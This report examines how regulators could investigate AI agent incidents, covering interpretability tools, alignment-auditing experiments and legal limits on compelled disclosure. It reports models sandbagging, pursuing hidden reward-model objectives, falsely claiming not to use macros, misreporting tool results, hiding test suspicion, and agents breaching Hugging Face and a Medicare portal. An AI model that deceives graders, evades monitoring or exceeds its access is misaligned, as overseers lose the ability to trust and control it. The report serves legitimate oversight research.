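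In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) changed only the models' number format, from one 16-bit type to another. Depending on the model and the test, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text, although repeated runs in the same format were identical. The researchers warn that this may prevent an auditor's copy of a model from reproducing the log. Different text does not always mean different behaviour. On one programming test, a model wrote identical text in both formats for only 26% of tasks, but the two programs got the same result on 98%. On a maths test, though, the same model's final answer changed between right and wrong on 19% of problems. All the models were small, so the rates for the largest commercial ones could be quite different.

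The number of requests in a batch is especially hard for an investigator to recreate, because it depends on what other customers were doing at that moment. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes software that gives identical results, down to the last bit, however the server batches its requests. A developer that used such software in its normal service could offer exact replays. Without it, the developer would have to log the hardware, number format and batching for each request, and might still not be able to reproduce the original.

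Rounding is a smaller problem for reading activations than these results suggest, because if investigators feed in the logged text, rounding changes the activations slightly but can't change the words. They can also check the replay against the probabilities the model assigns to the logged words. If word after word is very improbable, the investigators probably have the wrong version, settings or text.

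Rounding matters more when the model continues by itself, and most agents also use random sampling. A single continuation therefore shows little about why the agent made a payment. Investigators would need to run many continuations and count how often the model makes the same mistake.

### Four methods of interpretation

A replay of the bank agent's payment would give an investigator thousands of lists of unlabelled numbers. Researchers have developed several methods for interpreting them:

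| Method | Input | Output | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations at chosen tokens | A score for one property | Labelled examples to train it; someone who can choose them well |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from one layer | A short list of active features | A dictionary of features trained for that model and layer; an analyst to label them |
| Attribution graph | A prompt, one chosen output and a dictionary of features | A network of estimated influences on that output | The running model, with access to its internal calculations; a specialist to trace the network |
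| Activation verbaliser | One activation list | A few paragraphs of text | A full-size copy and a shortened copy of the model, both retrained; someone to check the claims |

A **probe** is a formula that tests for one property, such as deception. Researchers collect activations from honest and deceptive answers and find weights that separate the two groups. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. If there were only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, then (3, 1) would score 5 and (1, 4) would score −2. With a threshold of zero, the probe would flag the first as deceptive.

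A high probe score means that the activations resemble those from the deceptive examples, possibly for a reason unrelated to deception. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used probes to look for models that hid their abilities during tests. The probes correctly flagged one such model but also flagged harmless models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors found the scores hard to calibrate and didn't know how far to trust them.

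A **sparse autoencoder** breaks an activation list into a few "features" from a learned dictionary:

activation list ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed list of numbers that represents one feature, and each a is that feature's current strength. Most of the strengths are zero. In training, the autoencoder learns a dictionary of features that lets it rebuild activations as accurately as possible from only a few of them, without being told what they should mean. An analyst or another AI model labels each feature afterwards by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. If a feature is strongest in sentences about unpaid invoices, the analyst might label it "invoices", but the feature could equally represent debt or deadlines.

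The dictionary may also have no feature for the concept that matters. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator looked for behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. A sparse autoencoder raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 for one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, but gave little benefit across all the models. For a model that faked solutions to impossible coding problems, the autoencoder found features closely related to competitive programming, but the investigator didn't connect them to the faked solutions.

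An **attribution graph** estimates how features contributed to one particular output. The researcher picks a word the model wrote and calculates how much a small change in each feature would have changed the model's score for that word. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to study a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The graph indicated that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and that a feature for "ends in 91" had outweighed one for "ends in 92".

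A similar graph for the bank's agent might show whether the wrong account number came mainly from an invoice or from the customer's saved details. But the graph can include only features that are in the dictionary, and the influences it shows are estimates. Nobody has a set of correct graphs to measure its error rate against. Researchers can test individual links by changing a feature and seeing whether the output changes, but this takes time.

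An **activation verbaliser** describes an activation list in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version, called a natural language autoencoder, uses two copies of the model. The first turns the activations into text, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards the first copy for text that lets the second rebuild them accurately. The researchers measure success with

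1 − (error of the rebuilt activations ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

where the errors are average squared distances. A perfect score is 1, and their verbalisers reached between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the text are true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained false claims at a substantial rate, which didn't fall during training. For example, when the model read a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Its claims about general themes were more reliable than its claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, because they had no comparable way to check claims about what the model was planning or suspected.

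The researchers also trained versions that answer specific questions about activations. Rewording a question could shift a version's test scores by 10% in either direction, and one version invented a detailed but irrelevant reason for a model's answer. This is a particular danger in an investigation, because a regulator who asks whether the agent was guessing may prompt a plausible "yes" just by asking.

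### Readings that nobody can calibrate

Engineers can check a flight recorder's conversion formula against known sensor values. Researchers have to test their tools for reading a model's internal computations indirectly, because they can't set the model's suspicion or uncertainty to a known level.

One way to check these readings is to change the conditions and see whether the readings move in the expected direction. To find out whether their verbaliser could detect that a model suspected a test but hadn't written this down, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with real use, rewrote test questions to look more realistic, and altered the activations directly. The readings generally moved as expected. They can show that suspicion has risen or fallen, but the researchers caution that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time.

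Two tools that work as intended can also produce different explanations of the same behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model whose secret objective was to do whatever it expected a reward model to score highly. A reward model is a program that grades answers during training. The model they examined had learned from invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why.

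When this model added chocolate to a recipe, the sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for chocolate in recipes. The verbaliser, applied to the same layer, often described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. A verbaliser trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. All three descriptions fit what the researchers knew about the model, but a regulator might take the first as evidence of a harmless quirk and the second as evidence that the model will exploit its graders in other situations too.

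The researchers knew the right answer in this experiment because they had planted it, but a regulator with two such accounts in a real incident would have no known answer to check them against.

### Whether deeper access helps investigators

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who could only send a model inputs and read its outputs would miss important problems. There are too many possible inputs to try, and a developer that knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Access to internals would let auditors search for failures more efficiently, study the model's parts separately and retrain it to reveal dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Most outside auditors at the time received little of this.

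In 2025, Marks and other researchers at Anthropic tested how much the extra access helps. They gave human teams a model with the hidden reward-model objective and asked them to find out what was wrong with it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the objective.

That result shows auditors can sometimes uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to show which kind of access determined whether a team succeeded. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that auditors vary in skill, that there are too few experts for a statistically meaningful experiment, and that nobody can repeat the exercise after learning the answer.

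Anthropic therefore gave the task to AI agents, which can start fresh on each attempt. A single agent solved it in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, partly because individual agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. The agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model, because Anthropic had used this exercise to develop them.

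The two kinds of help were harder to separate than they seemed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained partly on the invented Oxford documents, and failed with one trained without them. The successful tool may have worked partly as an elaborate way of searching those documents. An investigator of a real incident wouldn't know which documents to include in the training data.

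The verbaliser did better in this respect. With it, agents could identify the hidden objective without any access to the training data, though it didn't help them find many more of the individual biases. Agents that could search all of the training data did worse than agents that could search only the early part, where the Oxford documents were, because they mostly looked in the wrong place.

*AuditBench* is a broader test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours. An AI investigator with an ordinary chat interface identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which did not use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second AI model write many different openings, which the target model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that used internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the investigator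 slightly worse on the models with the strongest training against confessing.

One of the internal tools altered a model's activations to make it more honest. It reduced the investigator's success rate to 22.3%, because the altered models often generated confessions to faults they didn't have. A regulator could easily mistake such a confession for the most important evidence in the case.

These results may understate the value of internal access. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly weak model by late 2026, and a better one might use the same tools more effectively. On the other hand, the researchers planted each behaviour with a short period of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops in the ordinary way.

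Taylor and colleagues' exercise, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how badly an audit can go when someone tries to defeat it. With text and probes, the auditors classified one of five models correctly. When they could also retrain the models, they classified two correctly. Retraining fully restored the performance of the models that were hiding their abilities, but it also improved some that weren't, so an improvement didn't prove concealment.

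Casper and colleagues were probably right that auditors need more than inputs and outputs, but so far the evidence is stronger for giving them training data and letting them experiment on the model than for having them interpret its activations. The evidence also comes from a different task than most incident investigations. The auditors in these exercises had to find an unknown fault in a model's behaviour, whereas the bank's regulator already knows which payment went wrong and can focus on a few hundred tokens. None of the published exercises discussed here tested that easier task.

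### How far to trust reasoning text

Reasoning text is much easier to read than activations, but it can omit even a decisive influence on the model's answer. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. Without other instructions, the model always gave one. When its standing instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. This behaviour depended heavily on the exact wording of the prompt.

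A record can also contain a false statement. During training, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without using macros (small programs that automate steps). The model used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True". An investigator could discover the falsehood by reading the script. The verbaliser's output suggested that the model was trying to mislead a grader, but nothing the model wrote stated that motive.

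The verbaliser also found signs of unwritten suspicion in Opus 4.6. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, it indicated that the model suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten sets, the model never wrote that it suspected one. These figures can't serve as a rate of omission, because nobody can fully verify the tool's readings. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the verbaliser detected suspicion less often than the model wrote about it, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

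Reasoning text may become less informative as models improve. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, examined how AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. AISI has since tracked this in its tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

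凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports two findings that bear directly on records. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working, and they are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still have difficulty keeping this up over very long reasoning. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models omit things in ordinary use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats oversight as including both tracking agents while they work and reconstructing incidents afterwards.

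The reasoning text's contents are therefore better evidence for an investigator than its omissions. If the bank agent wrote that it had found two account numbers and picked the first, that is a strong lead. A suspicious line in an invoice may have influenced the agent even if its reasoning text never mentioned the line.

The investigator can test this without interpreting any activations. Suppose the developer restarts the agent just before it opens the invoice and runs it 200 times with the original invoice and 200 times without the suspicious line. If the agent pays the wrong account 150 times in the first set and 3 times in the second, the line almost certainly made the mistake more likely. The agent has to write its reasoning afresh in each run, because the old reasoning could carry over the deleted line's influence. Anthropic used a similar method when it reran the Mythos 5 incident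 with edited evidence. The method works only for influences that somebody thinks to test, and it doesn't reveal how the line affected the model.

### What a developer could supply today

A developer that has kept the right model version and the full text could replay the incident and export the activations. For the illustrative 80-layer model, one list per layer for each of the 500 tokens before the payment comes to about 655 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A regulator with capable staff could train its own probes on such exports if it also had activations from labelled examples. It couldn't rerun the agent with an edited invoice, because that requires the model.

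The developer could also run those edited versions and apply any interpretability tools it already has. The raw output would be more useful than a summary because other experts could look for readings the developer overlooked or left out. The developer should also disclose how each tool performed on cases with known answers, including false alarms. The developer's researchers could add their best explanation of the payment and identify the evidence that doesn't fit it.

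Even under an order, a developer can't recover the activations if it has deleted the model version or if nobody has kept the text. If the service didn't use software that makes runs identical, rerunning the model may not reproduce the exact original numbers, though a close approximation should usually be enough.

Because activations have no codebook, no order can guarantee that the developer's explanation is complete, or that a model lacks a motive when no feature for it is found. If a regulator orders a developer only to "decode" the activations, the developer could comply by running a verbaliser and handing over several fluent paragraphs, some of which would probably be false.

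## Legal and security limits on compelled help

A developer that could supply readable logs, decrypted text or a replay may still have grounds to refuse. It could cite trade secrets, trade agreements, security, free speech, self-incrimination or cost. Most of these objections are much stronger against some orders than others.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A developer could argue that an order to disclose a trade secret is such a taking, because the secret is worth little once competitors know it. If the claim succeeded against the federal government, the developer would usually receive compensation but still have to comply with the order.

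In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered the safety data that companies had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register a pesticide. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data. It objected to the EPA publishing some of them and using them to assess competitors' products. The Court held that trade secrets are property, but its answer on whether the EPA had taken them depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

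| Date of submission | What the law promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality for trade secrets | Yes, if the EPA broke the promise and Monsanto did not receive adequate compensation |
| From October 1, 1978 | Ten years' exclusive use of some data, but public access to most safety data | No |

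If an AI law states in advance who may see a developer's format documentation and for what purpose, the developer has little room to claim compensation for that disclosure. But if the law promises confidentiality, a later government that publishes the documents may have to pay the developer.

Publication was also the problem in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), a case before the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the added ingredients of each brand, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this "could reduce risks to public health". The court struck the law down by two votes to one, though the two judges in the majority reasoned differently. Judge Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, thought that a merely possible benefit did not justify destroying valuable secrets. The state argued that companies accepted its terms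 by choosing to sell there. Torruella replied that Monsanto had received a registration and other benefits in return for its data, and that permission to sell a legal product was not a comparable benefit.

Texas also required ingredient lists for each brand, but it kept trade secrets from the public. The tobacco companies complied with this law and never challenged it. An AI regulator can likewise read a log schema in confidence and publish only its findings. In the bank example, the regulator could explain that the agent took an account number from a forged invoice without publishing the developer's table of event codes.

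If a state wanted to publish the table, the tobacco case would be a close and worrying precedent, because US developers generally don't need a licence to sell a model. California has so far prevailed in the first court test. The state requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, calling this a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general and hypothetical (AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026*).

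The law firm Jones Walker notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty. It also thinks xAI may have an argument, since developers of older systems had no warning that they would have to disclose anything. *Monsanto* does not settle this, because Monsanto had already given the EPA its early data without a promise of secrecy. A developer facing a new law still holds its secrets, a difference Torruella relied on.

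EU law deals with the same worry by restricting what officials can do with the material. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, authorities must protect trade secrets, request only strictly necessary data, keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. The European Commission's implementing regulation extends the confidentiality duty to outside experts, and the Commission can dismiss any who fail to protect the information.

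A company's secrets are harder to protect when they become evidence against another company. Suppose the Commission accuses a developer of hiding an incident, and its file includes a competitor's log documentation. The accused developer has a right to defend itself, but its engineers would learn about the competitor's product by reading the file. Under Article 8 of the regulation, the developer's employees see a redacted version, and only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole document. If one of these outsiders joins the accused company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must report it. These restrictions do not limit what the Commission itself can read.

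Trade secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees a record and the means of reading it, but a weak reason to withhold them from a regulator bound to secrecy.

### Trade agreements

Some trade agreements forbid governments to demand source code from each other's companies. A developer might argue that these clauses also protect its logs, tools and weights. The relevant texts appear in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), IP-Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 Free Software No Harm No Foul* (2015) and Travers Smith's *Digital Trade*:

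| Agreement | What a government can't demand | Room for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| US–Mexico–Canada, Article 19.16 | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | An exception for specific investigations, inspections, enforcement actions and court cases, with safeguards against leaks |
| Trans-Pacific, Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, on the same condition; software for critical infrastructure is exempt | No express exception for investigations, but the ban covers only conditions of market access |
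| EU–UK, Article 207 | Source code, whether or not it is a condition of market access | Exceptions for courts, tribunals, competition authorities and regulators of users' safety online, plus general exceptions |

The US withdrew from the Trans-Pacific agreement before it took effect, but the remaining countries kept the source code clause in its successor, as Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* shows.

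None of these clauses mentions log documentation. A table that defines event codes isn't source code, and neither is a decrypted passage of reasoning text. Weights are less clear, because a developer could argue that they determine an algorithm, which the North American agreement defines as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". But the clause protects only an algorithm expressed in source code, and weights are numbers that training produced. Letting a regulator use a reading tool also differs from giving it the tool's source code.

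The clauses would restrict some escrow rules. If the US required every developer to deposit its inference code with an agent before selling a model, that would be a condition of sale for a Canadian developer such as Cohere. The exception for a specific investigation would probably not cover a deposit that everyone has to make. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could also conflict with the clauses, because it would forbid deployment by a developer that withheld requested code. The US could still impose either rule on American companies, since the agreement protects only software owned by someone from another member country.

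The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *CUSMA 2026 Reversing Big Tech's Power Grab* warns that Article 19.16 could impede AI regulation despite its exception. That concern is reasonable for routine checks on every new model, but much weaker after an incident, when the regulator has a particular company and event to investigate. The agreement also lets regulators require a company to preserve its code for an investigation, and under a footnote, disclosing the code does not harm its status as a trade secret.

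The EU–UK clause is stricter because it also covers demands unconnected with market access. If the Commission evaluated a British developer's model and asked for source code, it would need one of the exceptions. The exception for protecting users online might suffice, or the general exceptions for matters such as public security. A financial regulator could use the agreement's separate exception for prudential rules to request the source code of a bank's software. American developers can't claim the clause's protection for software they own themselves.

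These agreements bind governments, so a developer would normally have to persuade its own government to complain.

The North American rules may also change. On July 1, 2026, the US declined to renew the USMCA in its current form, but the agreement remains in force (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review*, 2026). The three countries will review it every year, and it will expire on July 1, 2036 unless they extend it (White & Case, *USMCA 2026 Joint Review*, 2026). In early December, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said an interim deal might come at the G20 summit (EconoTimes, *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20*, 2026). ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible change, but identifies no comprehensive digital trade proposal from the US or Mexico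 in published government texts.

### What a thief would gain

When a regulator keeps a copy of sensitive information, thieves have another place to steal it from. For example, the SEC disclosed in 2017 that hackers had broken into its system for company filings in 2016 and might have traded on unpublished information.

The damage depends on what the regulator holds:

| Stolen item | What the thief gains | What the thief still needs |
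|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself, without the developer's monitoring | Chips and software to run it |
| Log schema | The meaning of each field, and hints about what the developer monitors | Stolen logs |
| Log viewer | A faster way to search logs | Stolen logs |
| Decryption tool that contains the key | Readable reasoning from every customer whose text the key protects | The encrypted text |
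| Probe or dictionary of features | Some of the developer's research | The model or its activations |
| Activation verbaliser | A retrained, full-size copy of the model | Chips and software to run it |

Stolen model weights could do much more harm than a leaked log schema. A thief could retrain the model to remove its safeguards and then use it for cyberattacks or sell it, and the developer could not recall the copy. A log schema might reveal that the software gives each document an "injection score", which would tell an attacker that the developer looks for planted instructions. That information is worth protecting, but an attacker who had it would still have to get past the check.

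A regulator should ask how an interpretability tool works before demanding a copy. The verbaliser contains a version of the whole model, so it is more sensitive than the term "interpretability tool" suggests. By contrast, a probe for a single layer of the illustrative 80-layer model would have about 8,192 weights and take up roughly 16 kilobytes.

Supervised access removes much of the danger because the model stays on the developer's computers. The developer can also limit how much data leaves them. Under a 10-gigabyte limit, an investigator could take at most 0.5% of a two-terabyte model but could still export the activations for 500 tokens 15 times. A size limit can't protect a decryption key, because a typical key is only 32 bytes. The key should stay in hardware that uses it without revealing it.

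If the Commission makes a developer switch off its logging during an evaluation, the developer could still count the bytes leaving the system to spot an attempt to copy the weights. This count would not record the evaluators' questions or results.

Security concerns therefore give a developer a strong reason not to hand over weights, or a tool that contains them, if supervised access would be enough to answer the same question. They give it little reason to withhold a log schema.

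### Compelled speech and compelled work

The First Amendment restricts the US government's power to make people speak. If writing software counts as speech, a developer could argue that an order to write a reading tool is unconstitutional. It might make the same argument about an order to explain its model.

The idea that code is speech owes much to Daniel Bernstein, who as a graduate student in California wanted to publish an encryption program. US export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules and those judges never decided it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals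 court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that decrypted DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

Both cases concerned people who wanted to publish code. In the San Bernardino case, Apple objected to being forced to write it. Apple argued that the order would make it express a view it rejected, and that conscripting its engineers would violate its right to due process. The case ended without a ruling on either argument.

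A more recent decision somewhat strengthens developers' position. A California law required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment. The court applied the strictest constitutional test because it thought the reports would make companies take positions on controversial questions. California later agreed not to enforce the provisions.

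Courts use a looser test for some factual disclosures in commerce. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to a state interest and not unduly burdensome. Judges disagree about how far this test extends beyond advertising. Who will see the information also matters. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an appeals court rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings, partly because only the SEC would see them.

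The meaning of an event code is factual and uncontroversial, but researchers can disagree about what a model's activations meant, and nobody may be able to prove them right. An order to adopt one interpretation as the company's own view would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than an order to supply the tool's raw output and the evidence for and against each reading. The state would also have a weak legal case for demanding the developer's opinion on whether its model was politically biased.

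xAI raised a speech claim against California's training data law as well. The judge rejected it along with the trade secret claim when he refused to block the law, according to Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense*.

Handing over an existing tool differs from writing one because the code already exists, and a company that produces it under an order does not thereby endorse anything. A new tool would require new code, but much of that code would express very little. A script that turns a proprietary log into a spreadsheet is more like a piece of equipment than an essay. A regulator could avoid most of the argument over compelled expression by ordering the result, such as a copy of the log in an open format, and letting the developer choose how to produce it.

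Regulation regularly requires companies to do technical work, which weakens a company's objection to compelled work. For example, the FAA expects an airline to test its aircraft if the recorder documentation is missing. The order binds the employer, so an engineer who dislikes the task can resign. The distinction between supplying a tool and building one therefore probably matters less for free speech than for cost and legal authority. A judge is more likely to uphold an order to build something if a statute clearly allows it.

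EU courts would be more likely to treat a similar complaint as an interference with the freedom to conduct a business and to ask whether the order was proportionate.

### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination does not extend to corporations, so a US developer cannot use it to withhold a readable log that may prove the company broke the law. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an employee who holds records for the company must produce them even if they would incriminate the employee. The employee can still refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them. A regulator could therefore obtain a log and its codebook but be unable to make a particular engineer explain them. The company would then normally have to find someone else to answer questions on its behalf.

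EU law gives companies slightly more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand documents and factual answers even if they help to prove an infringement, but cannot force a company to admit one. If the same rule applied to an AI developer, the Commission could ask what "r=7" means in its system's records or when the developer learned of an incident, but could not make it answer "Why did you breach your duty to report it?"

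### The cost of complying

A developer may object to the burden of answering a regulator even if it accepts that the regulator is entitled to an answer. US courts give agencies considerable latitude. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court required a demand to be within the agency's authority, reasonably definite and reasonably relevant to the investigation. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), an appeals court added that some burden is to be expected, and that it would normally intervene only if compliance threatened to unduly disrupt or seriously hinder the business's normal operations. Asking a large developer for a few days of an engineer's time would fall far short of that threshold, though ordering it to pause its service so that investigators could use all its chips might meet it.

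In the EU, the Commission's demands must be necessary and proportionate, and it must explain their purpose. The Court of Justice annulled a demand for information in *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016) because the Commission had been too vague about what it suspected. In *Qualcomm v Commission* (2021), the Court upheld an extensive demand despite the chipmaker's complaints about the work required. The AI Act's implementing regulation lets a developer ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. The Commission must consider whether a delay would harm the investigation.

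Some developers will face high costs because of their own earlier choices. In *Kozlowski v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1976), a US lawsuit over a child's pyjamas that had caught fire, the plaintiff wanted the retailer's records of similar accidents. Sears said that a search would be impractical because it filed complaints by the customer's name, not by product. The judge ordered it to produce the records anyway, reasoning that a company should not be able to defeat discovery by keeping an inadequate filing system. The decision doesn't bind regulators, but the reasoning carries over to a developer that never documented its log codes.

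The rule also affects what developers do before an incident. Suppose documenting a log format takes an engineer two days when the software is new, and reconstructing it later takes 40. If there is a 10% chance that a regulator will ask for it, leaving the format undocumented means an expected four days of later work, so documenting it now saves time on average. If the regulator would excuse the developer because 40 days is too burdensome, the expected work falls to zero, and the incentive to document disappears. It also disappears if the chance of a request is below 5%, which is a reason to require documentation directly instead of relying on the threat of a later order.

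The same reasoning applies to encryption. A developer that encrypts reasoning text to stop rivals from copying its model has a legitimate purpose, but it should still bear the cost of decrypting a few passages.

Activations are different because the developer did not choose an unreadable format over a readable one. The developer can fairly object to paying for open-ended research into what activations mean. Its objection to paying for a replay is much weaker if the replay is expensive only because the developer failed to save the right model version or settings.

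## What a regulator could practically demand

A demand for a table of event codes is much easier to justify than a demand for a model's weights. A regulator can therefore start with the least intrusive demand and ask for more only when it can name an unanswered question.

### Six demands, from documentation to weights

Figures marked "est." are rough estimates for an incident involving one run of one agent, at a large developer that has kept its records. They exclude time spent on legal disputes. GPUs are the specialised chips that run AI models.

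| Demand | Questions it answers | Time, staff and computing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format documentation | What does each field mean, and what records exist? | 1–5 days; one engineer, one analyst; ordinary computers (est.) | The documentation is out of date |
| Search and viewing software, with sample records | What did the agent do, and are there similar cases? | 1–3 weeks; one engineer, two analysts; one server (est.) | The software misses records or displays them wrongly |
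| Decrypted reasoning text | What did the model write about its choices? | 2–10 days; one engineer, two analysts; negligible computing (est.) | Readers mistake the text for a full account of the cause |
| Replay of the saved model version | Which inputs changed the behaviour, and how often does it recur? | 3–8 weeks; four specialists; about 3,200 GPU-hours (est.) | The reconstructed setting differs from the real one |
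| Supervised use of the developer's interpretability tools, with its staff | Are there signs of motives or suspicions that the model did not write down? | 1–3 months; two outside experts, two of the developer's researchers; up to a few thousand GPU-hours (est.) | A plausible but false reading |
| A copy of the weights | The same questions as replay, without relying on the developer's computers | 3–12 months to prepare a secure site; ten or more staff; at least 16 GPUs (est.) | Theft of the model |

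The replay figure is based on 400 half-hour runs on 16 GPUs each, half of them with an edited input, for a total of 3,200 GPU-hours. OpenAI has said that it spends more than $500,000 a day on a review that uses about 7,000 GPUs, or roughly $3 per GPU-hour. At that price, the runs would cost just under $10,000. The specialists' salaries would cost more than the computing.

These estimates can be compared with one real investigation. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR (a nonprofit that tests AI systems) and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each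 other. They used about $400,000 of free API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript if it all went on analysis. Their report came out four weeks after they first arrived.

This incident involved about 1,200 agents, so a single run should take far fewer resources to examine. But the investigation took longer than planned, which is a reason to avoid optimistic estimates. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back once to clarify how it had put the datasets together and again to provide a more complete set of transcripts. Investigators may spend much of their time finding out which records are missing.

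METR wants more access than this for the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, this would include running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months. Interviews are useful alongside any of the six demands. A search of the training data is best paired with replay, since both help to explain where a fault came from. In experiments with planted faults, access to the training data has been among the more useful kinds.

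### The Medicare portal

A smaller incident shows how much a regulator needs to demand when investigating. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare.

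OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed a Services Australia inbox for public tip-offs. According to the email, the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or personal information.

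The email offered a briefing and "supporting evidence", but the contents of that evidence do not appear to be public. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Three days later, neither side had released the agent's activity logs, Martin reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (2026).

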